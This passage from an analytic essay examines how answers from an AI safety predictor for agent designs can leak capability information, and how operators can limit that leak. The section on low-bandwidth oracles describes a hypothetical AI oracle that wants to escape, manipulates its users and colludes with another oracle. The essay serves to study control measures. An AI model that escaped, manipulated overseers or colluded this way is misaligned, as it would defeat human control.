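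Real agent designs probably don't meet even these looser conditions. Much of a design consists of discrete choices about code and training data, and a small change can break it completely. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that a rival would find a good design. But they do show that leaving numbers out of a comparison isn't enough to make it safe.

Comparisons can also be useful when designs are described in ordinary text. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better in experiments. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for groups of five experts voting together. Wen and colleagues suggest using such a system to rank ideas, or to reward another model for producing good ones. In *Teaching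 Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached 77.1% accuracy with a model of only 8 billion parameters. They propose using it to shortlist ideas before running experiments.

Both models needed training on thousands of past comparisons. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 saw the first fifth of each of two training runs and predicted which would end with the lower error. When the runs differed in their cooldown, the final phase in which training slows down, it ordered 73–77% of the pairs correctly. Only 33 such pairs counted toward the score. All these predictions are about performance, and a comparison of danger would reveal capability less directly. It would still indicate which design is more capable wherever the more capable design is usually the more dangerous one.

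An operator could reply only when the difference between two designs is large. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a similar rule for machine learning competitions, where contestants can exploit chance fluctuations by submitting many entries. The rule releases a new score only if an entry is significantly better than the contestant's previous best, which keeps the leaderboard accurate even after many submissions. It would do less to stop a rival, because it still reports every substantial improvement, which is what the rival is looking for. A stronger restriction is to compare designs only once, when the asker submits them together, and to refuse modified versions later.

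### Risk if the design works

A conditional answer gives the probability of harm on the assumption that the design works. Suppose one design has an 80% chance of working and another has a 1% chance, but each would cause serious harm half the time if it worked. The predictor answers "50%" for both, so the reply doesn't help the asker choose between them. If each design also had a 0.1% chance of causing harm when it failed, the unconditional risks would be about 40% and 0.6%, and the asker could tell from them which design was more likely to work.

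Conditional risk can still leak information about the design. If careful engineers tend to produce designs that are both more likely to work and more dangerous when they do, a high conditional risk is evidence of careful engineering. A rival may also be able to infer from it how powerful the finished agent would be. But it omits the predictor's own estimate of whether this design works.

The format also fails when a design can't work. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define the predictor's target probability only for conditions that have some chance of being true, and in the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues want guardrails to handle inconsistent conditions. If the predictor refuses to answer because the condition "this design works" is impossible, the asker learns that the design can't work.

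### Solving for the chance that it works

The protection fails if the asker can also get the unconditional risk. Suppose a design has a 40% risk overall, a 50% risk if it works and a 0.1% risk if it fails. The overall risk is an average of the other two, weighted by the chance p that the design works:

P(harm) = p × P(harm | works) + (1 − p) × P(harm | fails)

0.40 = p × 0.50 + (1 − p) × 0.001

p = (0.40 − 0.001) / (0.50 − 0.001) ≈ 0.80

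The asker now knows that the design has about an 80% chance of working, although the predictor never answered that question. He doesn't need the 0.1% figure, because he can assume that a failed design is harmless and divide 40% by 50%. This shortcut works whenever failed designs carry little risk. If the risk after failure were 20%, the true chance of the design working would be 67%, and if it were 50%, he could learn nothing about that chance from the answers.

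Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues use the same equation to test forecasting models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They ask a model for each probability separately and measure how far its answers are from satisfying the equation. For some of their checks, including one on conditional probabilities, consistency correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.9. A better predictor is therefore likely to make the asker's calculation more exact, but the asker can still estimate p when the answers have modest errors. If the 40% and the 50% could each be wrong by one percentage point, p would still be between 76% and 84%.

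The equation also shows which answers an operator can safely combine. The two conditional risks don't depend on p, so releasing both of them is no help in solving for it. The overall risk does depend on p, but on its own it leaves a wide range. An overall risk of 40% could come from a design that is certain to work and harmful 40% of the time, or from one that has a 40% chance of working and is then certain to cause harm. With both the overall risk and the risk if the design works, the asker can narrow this range to a single figure. *For any one design, the predictor should offer either conditional risk or unconditional risk, but never both.*

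The rule has to cover everyone who asks, because two people can each get one of the numbers and share them. It also has to cover questions that ask for the same number in other words:

- "What is the chance that this design works and causes harm?" The answer is about 40%, and dividing it by the conditional risk of 50% gives 80% again.
- "What is the chance of harm, given that Paris is in France?" The condition tells the predictor nothing, so this is the unconditional question in disguise.
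- "Is this design more dangerous than a 40% lottery?" Seven comparisons like this give the overall risk to within a percentage point, and so give p to within about two.

Comparative and conditional answers can undermine each other's protection. If an operator releases conditional risks for a design, comparisons involving that design must also be conditional. The predictor doesn't store earlier questions, so the operator needs to keep a record for each design and recognize slightly altered copies of it.

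### Conditions that leave a gap

How the asker describes the condition also matters. The asker may submit a complete design, with all its code and training instructions, and ask how dangerous it would be if it passed a stated set of tests. If the asker instead submits a design with an important part missing and begins with "given that someone has made this work", the predictor has to consider how someone could have done it.

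*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a predictor given a condition also infers the condition's likely causes. For example, if someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably in the ground today. The paper argues that this makes predictors more powerful, because a user could specify that a researcher starts a project and ask for the result a year later, which would require the model to predict the work in between.

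A rival could use conditional questions to fill in a missing step. Suppose there are ten known methods for giving an agent long-term memory and he doesn't know which one suits his design. He asks, "Given that this design works, what is the chance that it uses method 7?" If the answer is 70% rather than the 10% he would have guessed, he has learned an important part of the design from one number. The operator can prevent this by allowing only questions about harm and accepting only complete designs as conditions.

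Explanations can also reveal the missing step. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose has a component called the Explainer, which suggests unobserved facts that bear on a question, much as a mathematician might sketch the steps of a proof. The system can return these suggestions with its answer. If the question is about an incomplete design, they could include the missing step, so the operator should release the number without the explanation.

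Gaps also make the safety estimate less reliable. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a predictor that is given the fact that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If its data also show that he grew up there, it might infer that there has been an earthquake. Similarly, a predictor that has to assume a hopeless design works might infer that somebody quietly replaced half of it. It would then estimate the harm from the repaired design, not the one the researcher submitted.

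### Which decisions each answer supports

A comparison is enough when someone has to choose from a fixed set of options. For example, a company that already runs an agent may have to decide whether to replace it with an updated version. If the only question is which version is safer, the company doesn't need to know the absolute risk of each. It does need to know if it could also switch the agent off, because one version could have a 30% risk and the other 40%, and few people would want to run either.

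The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is also comparative. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. Doubling the odds raises a 1% risk to about 2% and a 30% risk to about 46%. The guardrail treats these increases alike because it measures the relative change in the odds, not the level of risk. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option and say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

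Conditional risk is useful for deciding on safeguards before anyone switches an agent on. A laboratory that has decided to test a design should prepare for the possibility that it works. If success would bring a 50% chance of serious harm, the laboratory needs strong containment whether the chance of success is 80% or 10%. But the conditional figure is a poor guide for dividing a limited safety budget among many designs, because most of them may never work.

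A low conditional risk doesn't show that a design is safe enough either, since a design can also cause harm when it fails. The predictor can also give the risk if the design fails. The overall risk must lie between the two figures, so the higher one is an upper limit, and the asker still can't work out p. If both figures are low enough, the laboratory can approve the design. But in the example they are 50% and 0.1%, so the laboratory knows only that the overall risk is at most 50%. It would have to reject the design even if the chance of success were only 1% and the overall risk about 0.6%.

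## Coarse risk categories

A laboratory deciding whether to approve a design may only need to know whether the design's risk is above some limit. A predictor can then answer with a category such as low, medium or high instead of an exact risk. An operator defines the format by choosing the categories, the borders between them, and the quantity being categorized.

It is easy to overlook which quantity a risk category measures. American meteorologists sort hurricanes into five categories by sustained wind speed. Hurricane Florence had weakened to Category 1 when it reached North Carolina in 2018, but it then dropped up to three feet of rain, which the scale doesn't measure.

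For agent designs, the categories could sort the overall risk of harm or the conditional risk, meaning the risk if the design works. The earlier pair of designs had overall risks of about 40% and 0.6% but the same conditional risk of 50%. Both would get the same reply if the categories sort conditional risk, whereas a 10% border on overall risk would separate them and show the asker which is more likely to work. Releasing both kinds of category is still a mistake. For example, if a design's overall risk is at least 30%, its conditional risk is between 40% and 60%, and failed designs are harmless, then it has at least a 50% chance of working.

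### Merging categories

Suppose the predictor divides the thousand designs into three categories instead of two. The eleven dangerous designs are "high", and the other 989 are now either "medium" or "low":

| Category | Designs | Designs that work | Chance that one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Medium | 189 | 8 | 4% |
| Low | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |

The three categories (low, medium and high) leak 0.069 bits of mutual information about whether a design works. Merging medium with low produces the plain verdict, which leaks 0.056 bits. Merging medium with high instead reduces the leak to 0.034 bits.

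Neither merger could have leaked more than the three-category format, because a merged reply is made only from the three-category reply. Statisticians call the merged format a garbling of the original, and in the early 1950s David Blackwell proved that no asker can make any decision better with a garbling than with the original.

Merging categories also lowers the maximum information an answer can leak, to 1 bit with two categories and log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits with three.

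Blackwell's result doesn't rank the two mergers against each other, because neither is a garbling of the other. The rival who builds one design whatever happens prefers the format that merges high with medium, which gives him a 3.4% chance of success, compared with 3.0% for the plain verdict. The rival who would pay $1 million for a chance at a $10 million agent gains about $89,000 on average from the plain verdict. In the other format, the warning covers 200 designs, of which 18 (9%) work. He needs a 10% chance to break even, so he never builds and the answer is worth nothing to him.

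Reducing the number of categories can also reveal more to some askers if the borders move. A single border at 5% allows two possible replies, while borders at 1% and 10% allow three. But if the true risk is 7%, an asker who wants to know whether it is above 5% can find out only with the single border.

The wider warning hides the working designs better because it applies to more designs, but this also makes it less useful to the careful researcher, who now has 200 designs to avoid even though 189 of them are not dangerous.

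### The low-bandwidth oracle

AI safety researchers first proposed limiting an AI to a few possible replies because they feared that a very intelligent "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, could manipulate its users into giving it more power. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists several earlier proposals for preventing this, including permitting only yes-or-no answers and resetting the oracle after every question so that it could not manipulate a person over a long conversation.

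Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the restriction on answers into a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible output that would lead people to release it. The oracle would choose that output if it could choose freely, so its designers limit it to a list of replies that they know or strongly suspect to be safe. To allow general answers, the designers can estimate the length of the shortest message that could manipulate a reader and permit only shorter ones.

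A list of this kind does little to prevent leakage, as one of their own examples shows. They suggest giving the oracle a list of research projects and asking which is most likely to succeed. The users would fund its choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Naming one of 32 projects takes 5 bits, which is probably too short a message to manipulate anyone. But if the projects are agent designs, a rival would want to know which one the oracle chose.

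Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn about combining answers. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. Each oracle has only 32 possible replies, but together they can produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages. One of those may be dangerous, and if nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two oracles could collude to deliver it.

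The proposed remedy is to split a question into parts that people can check separately, and to settle each oracle's reward before asking the next one. This removes the incentive to collude, but it doesn't prevent leakage. Two honest answers together also identify one of 1,024 possibilities, and checking them only confirms that they are correct.

### Interval statements

Near the border between two risk categories, a small error in the predictor's estimate can put a design in the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues (2026) deal with this by distinguishing the predictor's estimate, Q, from the ideal probability, P, that perfect reasoning from the same data would give. The statement "P is between 10% and 30%" is then either true or false, even if the event itself is uncertain or concerns something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions.

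The predictor can't calculate P exactly, so it needs a margin δ for its own error. If Q is within δ of P with probability greater than 1 − β, then with the same probability

l + δ < Q < h − δ implies l < P < h

where l and h are the lower and upper limits. With a margin of two percentage points, the predictor can place P between 10% and 30% whenever its own estimate is between 12% and 28%.

This leaves no reply for an estimate between 8% and 12%, which isn't safely on either side of the 10% border. An operator might add a reply such as "too close to call" for these cases. But that reply would reveal more than "between 10% and 30%" does, because it narrows the estimate to a four-point band rather than a 16-point one (12% to 28%).

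The same paper describes a format in which this is less of a problem. The predictor replies "true" if a probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Since "unknown" can cover nearly the whole range, it reveals little about the probability.

For risk categories, a simpler solution is to treat every estimate of 8% or more as over the border. "Low" is then reliable and the format needs no extra reply, although some designs with risks of 8% or 9% will get an unnecessary warning. The margin covers only the predictor's distance from ideal reasoning. If the data are poor, P itself can be far from what actually happens. Bengio and colleagues also leave measuring the error from limited computing power to future work, so an operator doesn't yet have a principled way to choose δ.

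### Finding a border

An asker who can vary a design can learn much more than its risk category. Suppose a developer can let an agent work without human approval for anywhere from 0 to 1,000 hours, and the predictor rates the risk "low" at 0 hours and "high" at 1,000. The asker can halve the range with each question, so ten questions are enough to find where the rating changes to within about one hour (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

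The asker knows that the border between the categories is at a risk of 10%, so he has found a setting where the risk is almost exactly 10%, although no reply contained a number. The search needs only two starting settings that fall in different categories. If the risk rises and falls several times between them, the search still ends at a setting where it crosses 10%.

He can also measure the risk of a design that is far from the 10% border. As with comparisons, he submits a version that starts only with some chance s, and varies s. If the design has a 40% risk, the version's risk is s × 40%, which crosses the border when s is 25%. With ten questions, he can find this value of s to within about 0.1 percentage points, and dividing 10% by it gives the design's risk to within about 0.2 points. For a design below the border, he can instead mix in some chance of starting an agent that he knows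 is dangerous.

To stop such searches, the operator could give every version of a design the category of the most dangerous version. This works only if the operator's software can recognize when a design is a version of an earlier one, and it also puts a warning on harmless versions.

Known category borders also influence honest developers. Many French labor rules begin at 50 employees, and an unusual number of French companies have 49. A developer who knows where "high" begins has a similar reason to make an agent as powerful as possible while keeping it below that point. Designs labeled "low" may then cluster just below the border, where a small error by the predictor is most likely to make the label wrong.

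### Borders that follow a decision

An operator can avoid arbitrary category boundaries by basing the categories on the actions the asker might take. If a laboratory is deciding whether to build a design as it is, build it with safeguards, or not build it, three categories are enough. Finer ones would reveal more capability detail without improving the decision.

Costs determine where the borders should be. Suppose serious harm would cost $1 billion, safeguards cost $9 million and prevent nine in ten cases of harm, and the agent is worth $29 million to its developer. With a risk r and amounts in millions of dollars, the expected costs are:

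- 1,000 × r for building without safeguards;
- 9 + 100 × r for building with them;
- 29 for not building, which is the value of the lost agent.

The first two are equal when r is 1%, and the last two are equal when r is 20%. The laboratory should therefore build freely below 1%, add safeguards between 1% and 20%, and not build above 20%.

Errors close to these borders cost little because the two choices cost nearly the same there. If the predictor puts a design with a 1.1% risk in the lowest category, the expected loss is $0.9 million, compared with $81 million for a design with a 10% risk. But this is true only for the party whose costs were used to set the borders. A developer who would pay for only a tenth of the harm would add safeguards only above a 10% risk, and would choose to build at any level of risk. The people who would suffer the rest of the harm need borders at 1% and 20%.

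Sorting by decision also changes what the answers reveal. Suppose the predictor replies "build" to the ten designs that work and are safe, and "do not build" to the other 990, whether they are dangerous or merely useless. The careful researcher gets the designs she wants. Only ten of the 990 rejected designs work, so a reckless rival who hears "do not build" lowers his estimate of the chance that the design works from 2% to 1%, whereas a warning under the plain verdict raised it to 91%.

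This format still reveals which safe designs work, so it suits an operator who mainly wants to keep dangerous designs out of a rival's hands. It also gives less of a safety verdict, since someone who has already built an agent can't tell from "do not build" whether it is dangerous. Adding a "build with safeguards" reply would again reveal many of the dangerous designs that work. If safeguards would make six of the ten dangerous working designs acceptable, that reply would identify those six, and a rival could build them without the safeguards.

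### Published risk tiers

AI companies already release risk categories for their own models. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, which reports on tests and safeguards. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose skills are the bottleneck in developing new ones. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

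Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

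Two thresholds make three categories, so the category alone can convey at most 1.58 bits, and much less when readers expect the same result as last time. The accompanying text conveys more. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on previous models, and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such qualifications let readers estimate roughly how close a model is to a threshold. The September card for Mythos 5.1 is also more than 200 pages long and includes results from tests on designing RNA sequences. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is redacted, so some information stays private.

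A published category may reflect precaution more than measured capability. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model belonged in a higher risk category, so it applied that category's safeguards. More recently, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the protections it had used for Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". Readers learn which safeguards the company chose, but not whether it thinks the model is clearly over the threshold. Uncertainty can also change a category, as in the September 1 card, where Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

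The thresholds between categories can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold once concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic's revised wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but readers comparing categories from before and after the revision need to know that the definition changed.

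The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also had two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. The thresholds corresponded to decisions about safeguards, which were required before release at High and also during development at Critical.

Publishing a category does limited damage when the model already exists. An attacker who sees "CB-1" learns that the model would be useful, but he still has to get past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A design that nobody has built yet lacks these protections.

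The safeguards depend on separating harmless requests from dangerous ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The model continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Each mistaken refusal may do little harm, but the harm adds up because a widely used model can make many of them.

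*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, describes a test of 542 biology prompts. Experts wrote the prompts and sorted them by who should get an answer, into topics to restrict, topics for verified researchers, and topics for everyone. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly because models' refusals can change after release. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%, a change an outsider could detect only by asking the same questions again.

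### When coarser grades inform the public better

Merging categories can't give an asker more information about a design he has already submitted. But it can lead more developers to submit their designs, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) showed in *Coarse Grades* that this can leave the public better informed overall.

In their model, each firm knows the quality of its product, a number between 0 and 1, but the public doesn't. A certifier can measure quality perfectly, but firms decide whether to apply, and applying has a cost. The public then estimates each product's quality from its grade, or from the lack of one. A firm applies if the grade raises this estimate by more than the cost.

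Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying for certification costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. The public values uncertified products at 0.4, the average of everything below 0.8, so a firm with a quality of 0.6 would gain only 0.2 by applying. If the certifier instead publishes only "pass" for products above 0.5, the public values a pass at 0.75 and an uncertified product at 0.25. The gain from a pass is then 0.5, which is more than the cost, so every firm in the top half applies, including the one at 0.6.

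Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure the public's ignorance by the average squared error of its estimates. In this example, the error is about 0.043 with exact scores and 0.021 with pass-fail grades. It falls to 0.011 with a mixed scheme that gives a plain pass to firms scoring between 0.4 and 0.8 and publishes exact scores above that. Pass-fail grades beat exact scores only if applying costs more than about 0.31, because at lower costs most firms apply even when exact scores are published.

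The argument depends on certification being voluntary, and real labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, and only five had exact grades or more than a few levels. The five mandatory labels all had fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use. Coarse grades may have other benefits. *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, by Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, presents a model in which credit rating agencies keep ratings coarse to maximize their own revenue, but this may also be best for society.

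Developers of AI agents might avoid a public safety predictor if its exact scores would expose their best designs to rivals. Coarse risk categories would reveal less, so developers would have less reason not to apply. If the law required every developer to submit its designs, coarse categories would no longer be needed to encourage applications, but the need to protect capability detail would remain.

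Average error is also a poor measure of safety. None of the three schemes identifies the worst products, because their makers never apply. With pass-fail grades, the public can't tell a product with a quality of 0.45 from one with a quality of 0.01. For agent designs, where quality would mean safety, people most need to know about the design at 0.01.

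## Probabilities of limited precision, and what confidence reveals

Laboratories with different limits on risk need different cutoffs between risk categories, but they can all use the same probability, because each can compare it with its own limit. An operator who releases probabilities has to decide how many digits to give.

### What each digit costs

A probability with two decimals has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so one answer can convey at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. Each further decimal allows about ten times as many values and adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

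| Decimals | Possible replies | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 101 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1,001 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 100,001 | 16.6 |

Whether a design works is a yes-or-no fact, so a probability can convey at most one bit about it, however many digits it has. But the extra digits may help a rival identify a secret design. Suppose he has overheard that a competitor's design got a risk of 0.31724, and he submits 1,000 guesses at the design to see whether any gets the same number. If the risks of his guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about ten will round to 0.32 by chance. The chance that any wrong guess matches all five decimals is only about 1%, so a match almost certainly means that he has found the design.

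Decimal probabilities also waste capacity. Two decimal places distinguish a risk of 52% from one of 53%, which hardly matters, but round both 0.4% and 0.01% to 0.00. An operator could instead permit only odds that are powers of two, from 1:8,192 to 8,192:1. That allows 27 replies, or 4.8 bits, and puts 0.4% and 0.01% five steps apart. Within this range, rounding changes the odds by a factor of at most about 1.4.

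### How much precision a decision needs

The costs of a decision determine its risk threshold, as they did the borders between risk categories. If serious harm would cost $1 billion and an agent is worth $100 million, a laboratory should build the agent only if the risk of harm is below 10%. Building it at a risk of 10.2% would be a small mistake, losing $2 million on average.

Suppose the risks of submitted designs range evenly from 0 to 20%, and the laboratory builds whenever the rounded answer is 10% or less. It then makes a mistake only with designs that have a risk slightly above 10% and get the answer "10%":

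| Answer rounded to the nearest | Designs built by mistake | Their average excess risk | Average loss per design submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 2.5 points | $6.25 million |
| 1 point | 2.5% | 0.25 points | $62,500 |
| 0.1 points | 0.25% | 0.025 points | $625 |

Each extra digit makes mistakes ten times rarer and ten times cheaper, so the loss falls a hundredfold. The second decimal saves about $6.2 million per design and the third only about $62,000, yet each adds 3.3 bits to the information the answer can leak. If the operator knows that the limit is 10%, an answer of "above" or "below" is enough.

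In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, said in comments to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the best forecasters. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

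That matters for agents because a laboratory may refuse any design with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A probability rounded to two decimals is useless to such a laboratory, because it can't show that a design falls below that limit. The laboratory needs fine steps near zero but not around 50%, where it would reject the design whatever the exact figure.

### Calibration and sharpness

The precision of an answer limits how much it can reveal, but it may reveal less. A predictor that replies 0.01100 to every question gives no information, even though it reports five decimal places.

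A predictor that gives every design a 1.1% probability of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated if 1.1% of designs are dangerous. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that the base rate, the overall frequency of an event, is always a reliable forecast, though not an informative one. It lacks sharpness, the extent to which calibrated probabilities differ from the base rate.

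Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example with two equally common kinds of case. An event happens 90% of the time in one kind and 10% of the time in the other. A predictor that replies 90% and 10% accordingly is calibrated, and so is one that always replies 50%. For calibrated forecasts F of an event E, the information conveyed is

I(E; F) = H(E) − average of h(F)

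where h(f) is the entropy of an event with probability f. The formula follows from calibration. Once such a predictor has replied 90%, the event really does have a 90% chance, so the asker's remaining uncertainty is h(0.9), or 0.47 bits. The event starts with one bit of entropy, so the sharper predictor conveys 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The other conveys 1 − 1 = 0.

Forecasting accuracy depends on the same quantity. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. A calibrated predictor's average penalty is the average of h(F), and the number of bits by which it improves on the base rate equals the number of bits its forecasts reveal about the event. An operator therefore can't make a calibrated predictor's released forecasts of danger more accurate by this score without revealing more about danger.

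They could still reveal less about capability. Of the thousand designs, 20 work and 11 are dangerous, and ten do both. Here are four calibrated predictors of danger:

| Predictor's replies | Bits about danger | Bits about whether a design works |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% for every design | 0 | 0 |
| 10% for 110 designs, 0% for the rest | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| 100% for the 11 dangerous designs, 0% for the rest | 0.087 | 0.056 |
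| 50% for the 20 working designs, 0.1% for the rest | 0.056 | 0.141 |

The predictor that replies "10%" has narrowed the danger to 110 designs, which include all 11 dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones. In this case, its less precise answer reveals less about which designs work. If 10 of the dangerous designs and one of the harmless ones work, a warning raises the chance that a design works from 2% to 10%, while the exact verdict raises it to 91%.

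The predictor that replies "50%" is an exception to the pattern. It can recognize a working design but can't tell whether the design is dangerous. Its forecasts never exceed 50% and are less informative about danger than the exact verdict, yet a rival can use them to identify exactly which designs work. A vaguer reply about danger can reveal more about capability because the capability leak depends on which designs get the same reply, while sharpness measures only what the replies reveal about danger. The operator should therefore check how many of the designs behind each possible reply work, as well as how confident the reply is.

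### Replacing a probability with the average of its bin

Reducing the sharpness of forecasts is more useful if they stay calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that, for any decision, someone maximizing expected payoff can act on calibrated predictions as if they were correct.

Ordinary rounding can break calibration. Suppose a calibrated predictor assigns a 12% risk to 100 designs and a 16% risk to 300 others. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points labels the first group "10%" and the second "20%". Harm will still follow in 12% of the first group and 16% of the second, so both labels are wrong.

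The operator can instead put all 400 designs in one bin, from 10% to 20%, and give each of them the bin's average:

(100 × 12% + 300 × 16%) / 400 = 15%

Among these designs, about 12 + 48 = 60 will cause harm, and 60 is 15% of 400. The same argument works for any bin B:

P(E | F in B) = average of P(E | F) over B = average of F over B

The first step averages the chance of harm over the forecasts in the bin, weighted by how often each occurs. The second uses calibration, meaning that P(E | F) equals F. The reply is the bin's average forecast, so it equals the frequency of harm among the designs that get that reply.

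The proof requires a calibrated predictor, but Bröcker's analysis provides a remedy for one that isn't. He shows that every conditional probability is a reliable forecast, so the operator can reply with the true frequency of harm in each bin instead of the average of the predictor's numbers. In practice, someone has to estimate that frequency from past cases, which is difficult when the harm is rare or has never happened. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) covers predictors that are only roughly calibrated, and states that a rule that turns their continuous output into a few discrete reports inevitably adds some calibration error.

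Rounding does the most damage near zero. If 1,000 designs each have a 0.4% risk and the predictor rounds it to 0%, about four will cause harm despite the answer of 0%. If the harm is $1 billion, the expected cost of each design is $4 million. A laboratory that believes the 0% would build an agent worth only $1 million and lose $3 million on average. Answering "0.4%" instead of "0%" for every design in that bin would have prevented this without increasing the number of possible answers.

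Bin averages are correct only for the mix of designs that produced them. If a developer submits only designs like the 300 with a 16% risk, the reply "15%" is slightly too low for every one of them.

The averages can also leak if the operator keeps updating them. Suppose a bin contains nine designs with an average risk of 12%, and a competitor's new submission moves the average to 12.8%. Anyone who sees both figures can work out the new design's risk:

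10 × 12.8% − 9 × 12% = 20%

The operator can prevent this by calculating the averages once, from a fixed set of reference designs, and publishing them in advance. A reply then reveals only which bin the design is in.

### What stated uncertainty adds

A predictor can arrive at the same probability for different reasons. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to average the predictions of many theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. If every plausible theory gives a design a 50% risk, the average is 50% and the figure is well supported. If the weight is split equally between a theory that assigns a 100% risk and one that assigns 0%, the average is also 50%, but the predictor has no evidence for choosing between them.

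The difference doesn't matter for a single bet, but it becomes valuable when a rival has several similar designs. Suppose he has ten designs based on the same principle, each costing $6 million to build and worth $10 million if it works. For simplicity, assume that these designs are dangerous exactly when they work, so a 50% risk is also a 50% chance of success.

- If the 50% is well supported and each design succeeds or fails independently, building one loses $1 million on average. The first result says nothing about the others, so he builds none.
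- If the 50% comes from two theories that disagree about the principle, the first design still loses $1 million on average. But if it works, the other nine will work too, for a profit of $36 million. This happens half the time, so his expected profit is $17 million.

He has no reason to build if he sees only the number. If the answer adds "theories disagree", he learns that one experiment would settle the matter, which makes the experiment worth paying for. A safety researcher may want the same information for the same reason.

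The gap between the predictor's estimate and the ideal probability is a further source of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues call it computational uncertainty, because more computation reduces it but more data would not. If a predictor's output shows that its uncertainty is mainly of this kind, a rival learns that existing data already imply the answer, and that money is better spent on computing than on laboratory work.

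An outcome that looks like pure chance to the predictor may be predictable to someone with more information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that irreducible uncertainty always depends on what an observer can see. For example, a rival with private test results may be able to improve on a "well supported" 50%.

Releasing this information can use a lot of capacity. An interval whose ends each have two decimals has 5,151 possible values, or 12.3 bits, nearly twice as many bits as a single probability. A label with two settings, such as "further study could change this estimate" and "further study is unlikely to change it", adds only one bit.

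Intervals can also expose other people's research. If one version of the predictor puts the risk of a family of designs between 10% and 90%, and the next version puts it between 48% and 52%, somebody has probably run experiments whose results have reached the training data. A rival could watch for such changes to find out which lines of work are active.

An operator can get much of the safety benefit of the interval without showing it to anyone. Bengio and colleagues propose that a guardrail should use a stricter threshold when its estimate of harm is uncertain. The operator's software can apply this rule internally and release only the decision.

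### Copying a model through its answers

Digits also carry information about the predictor that produced them. A rival who can build a good copy of the predictor can question the copy in private, with no limit on the number of questions.

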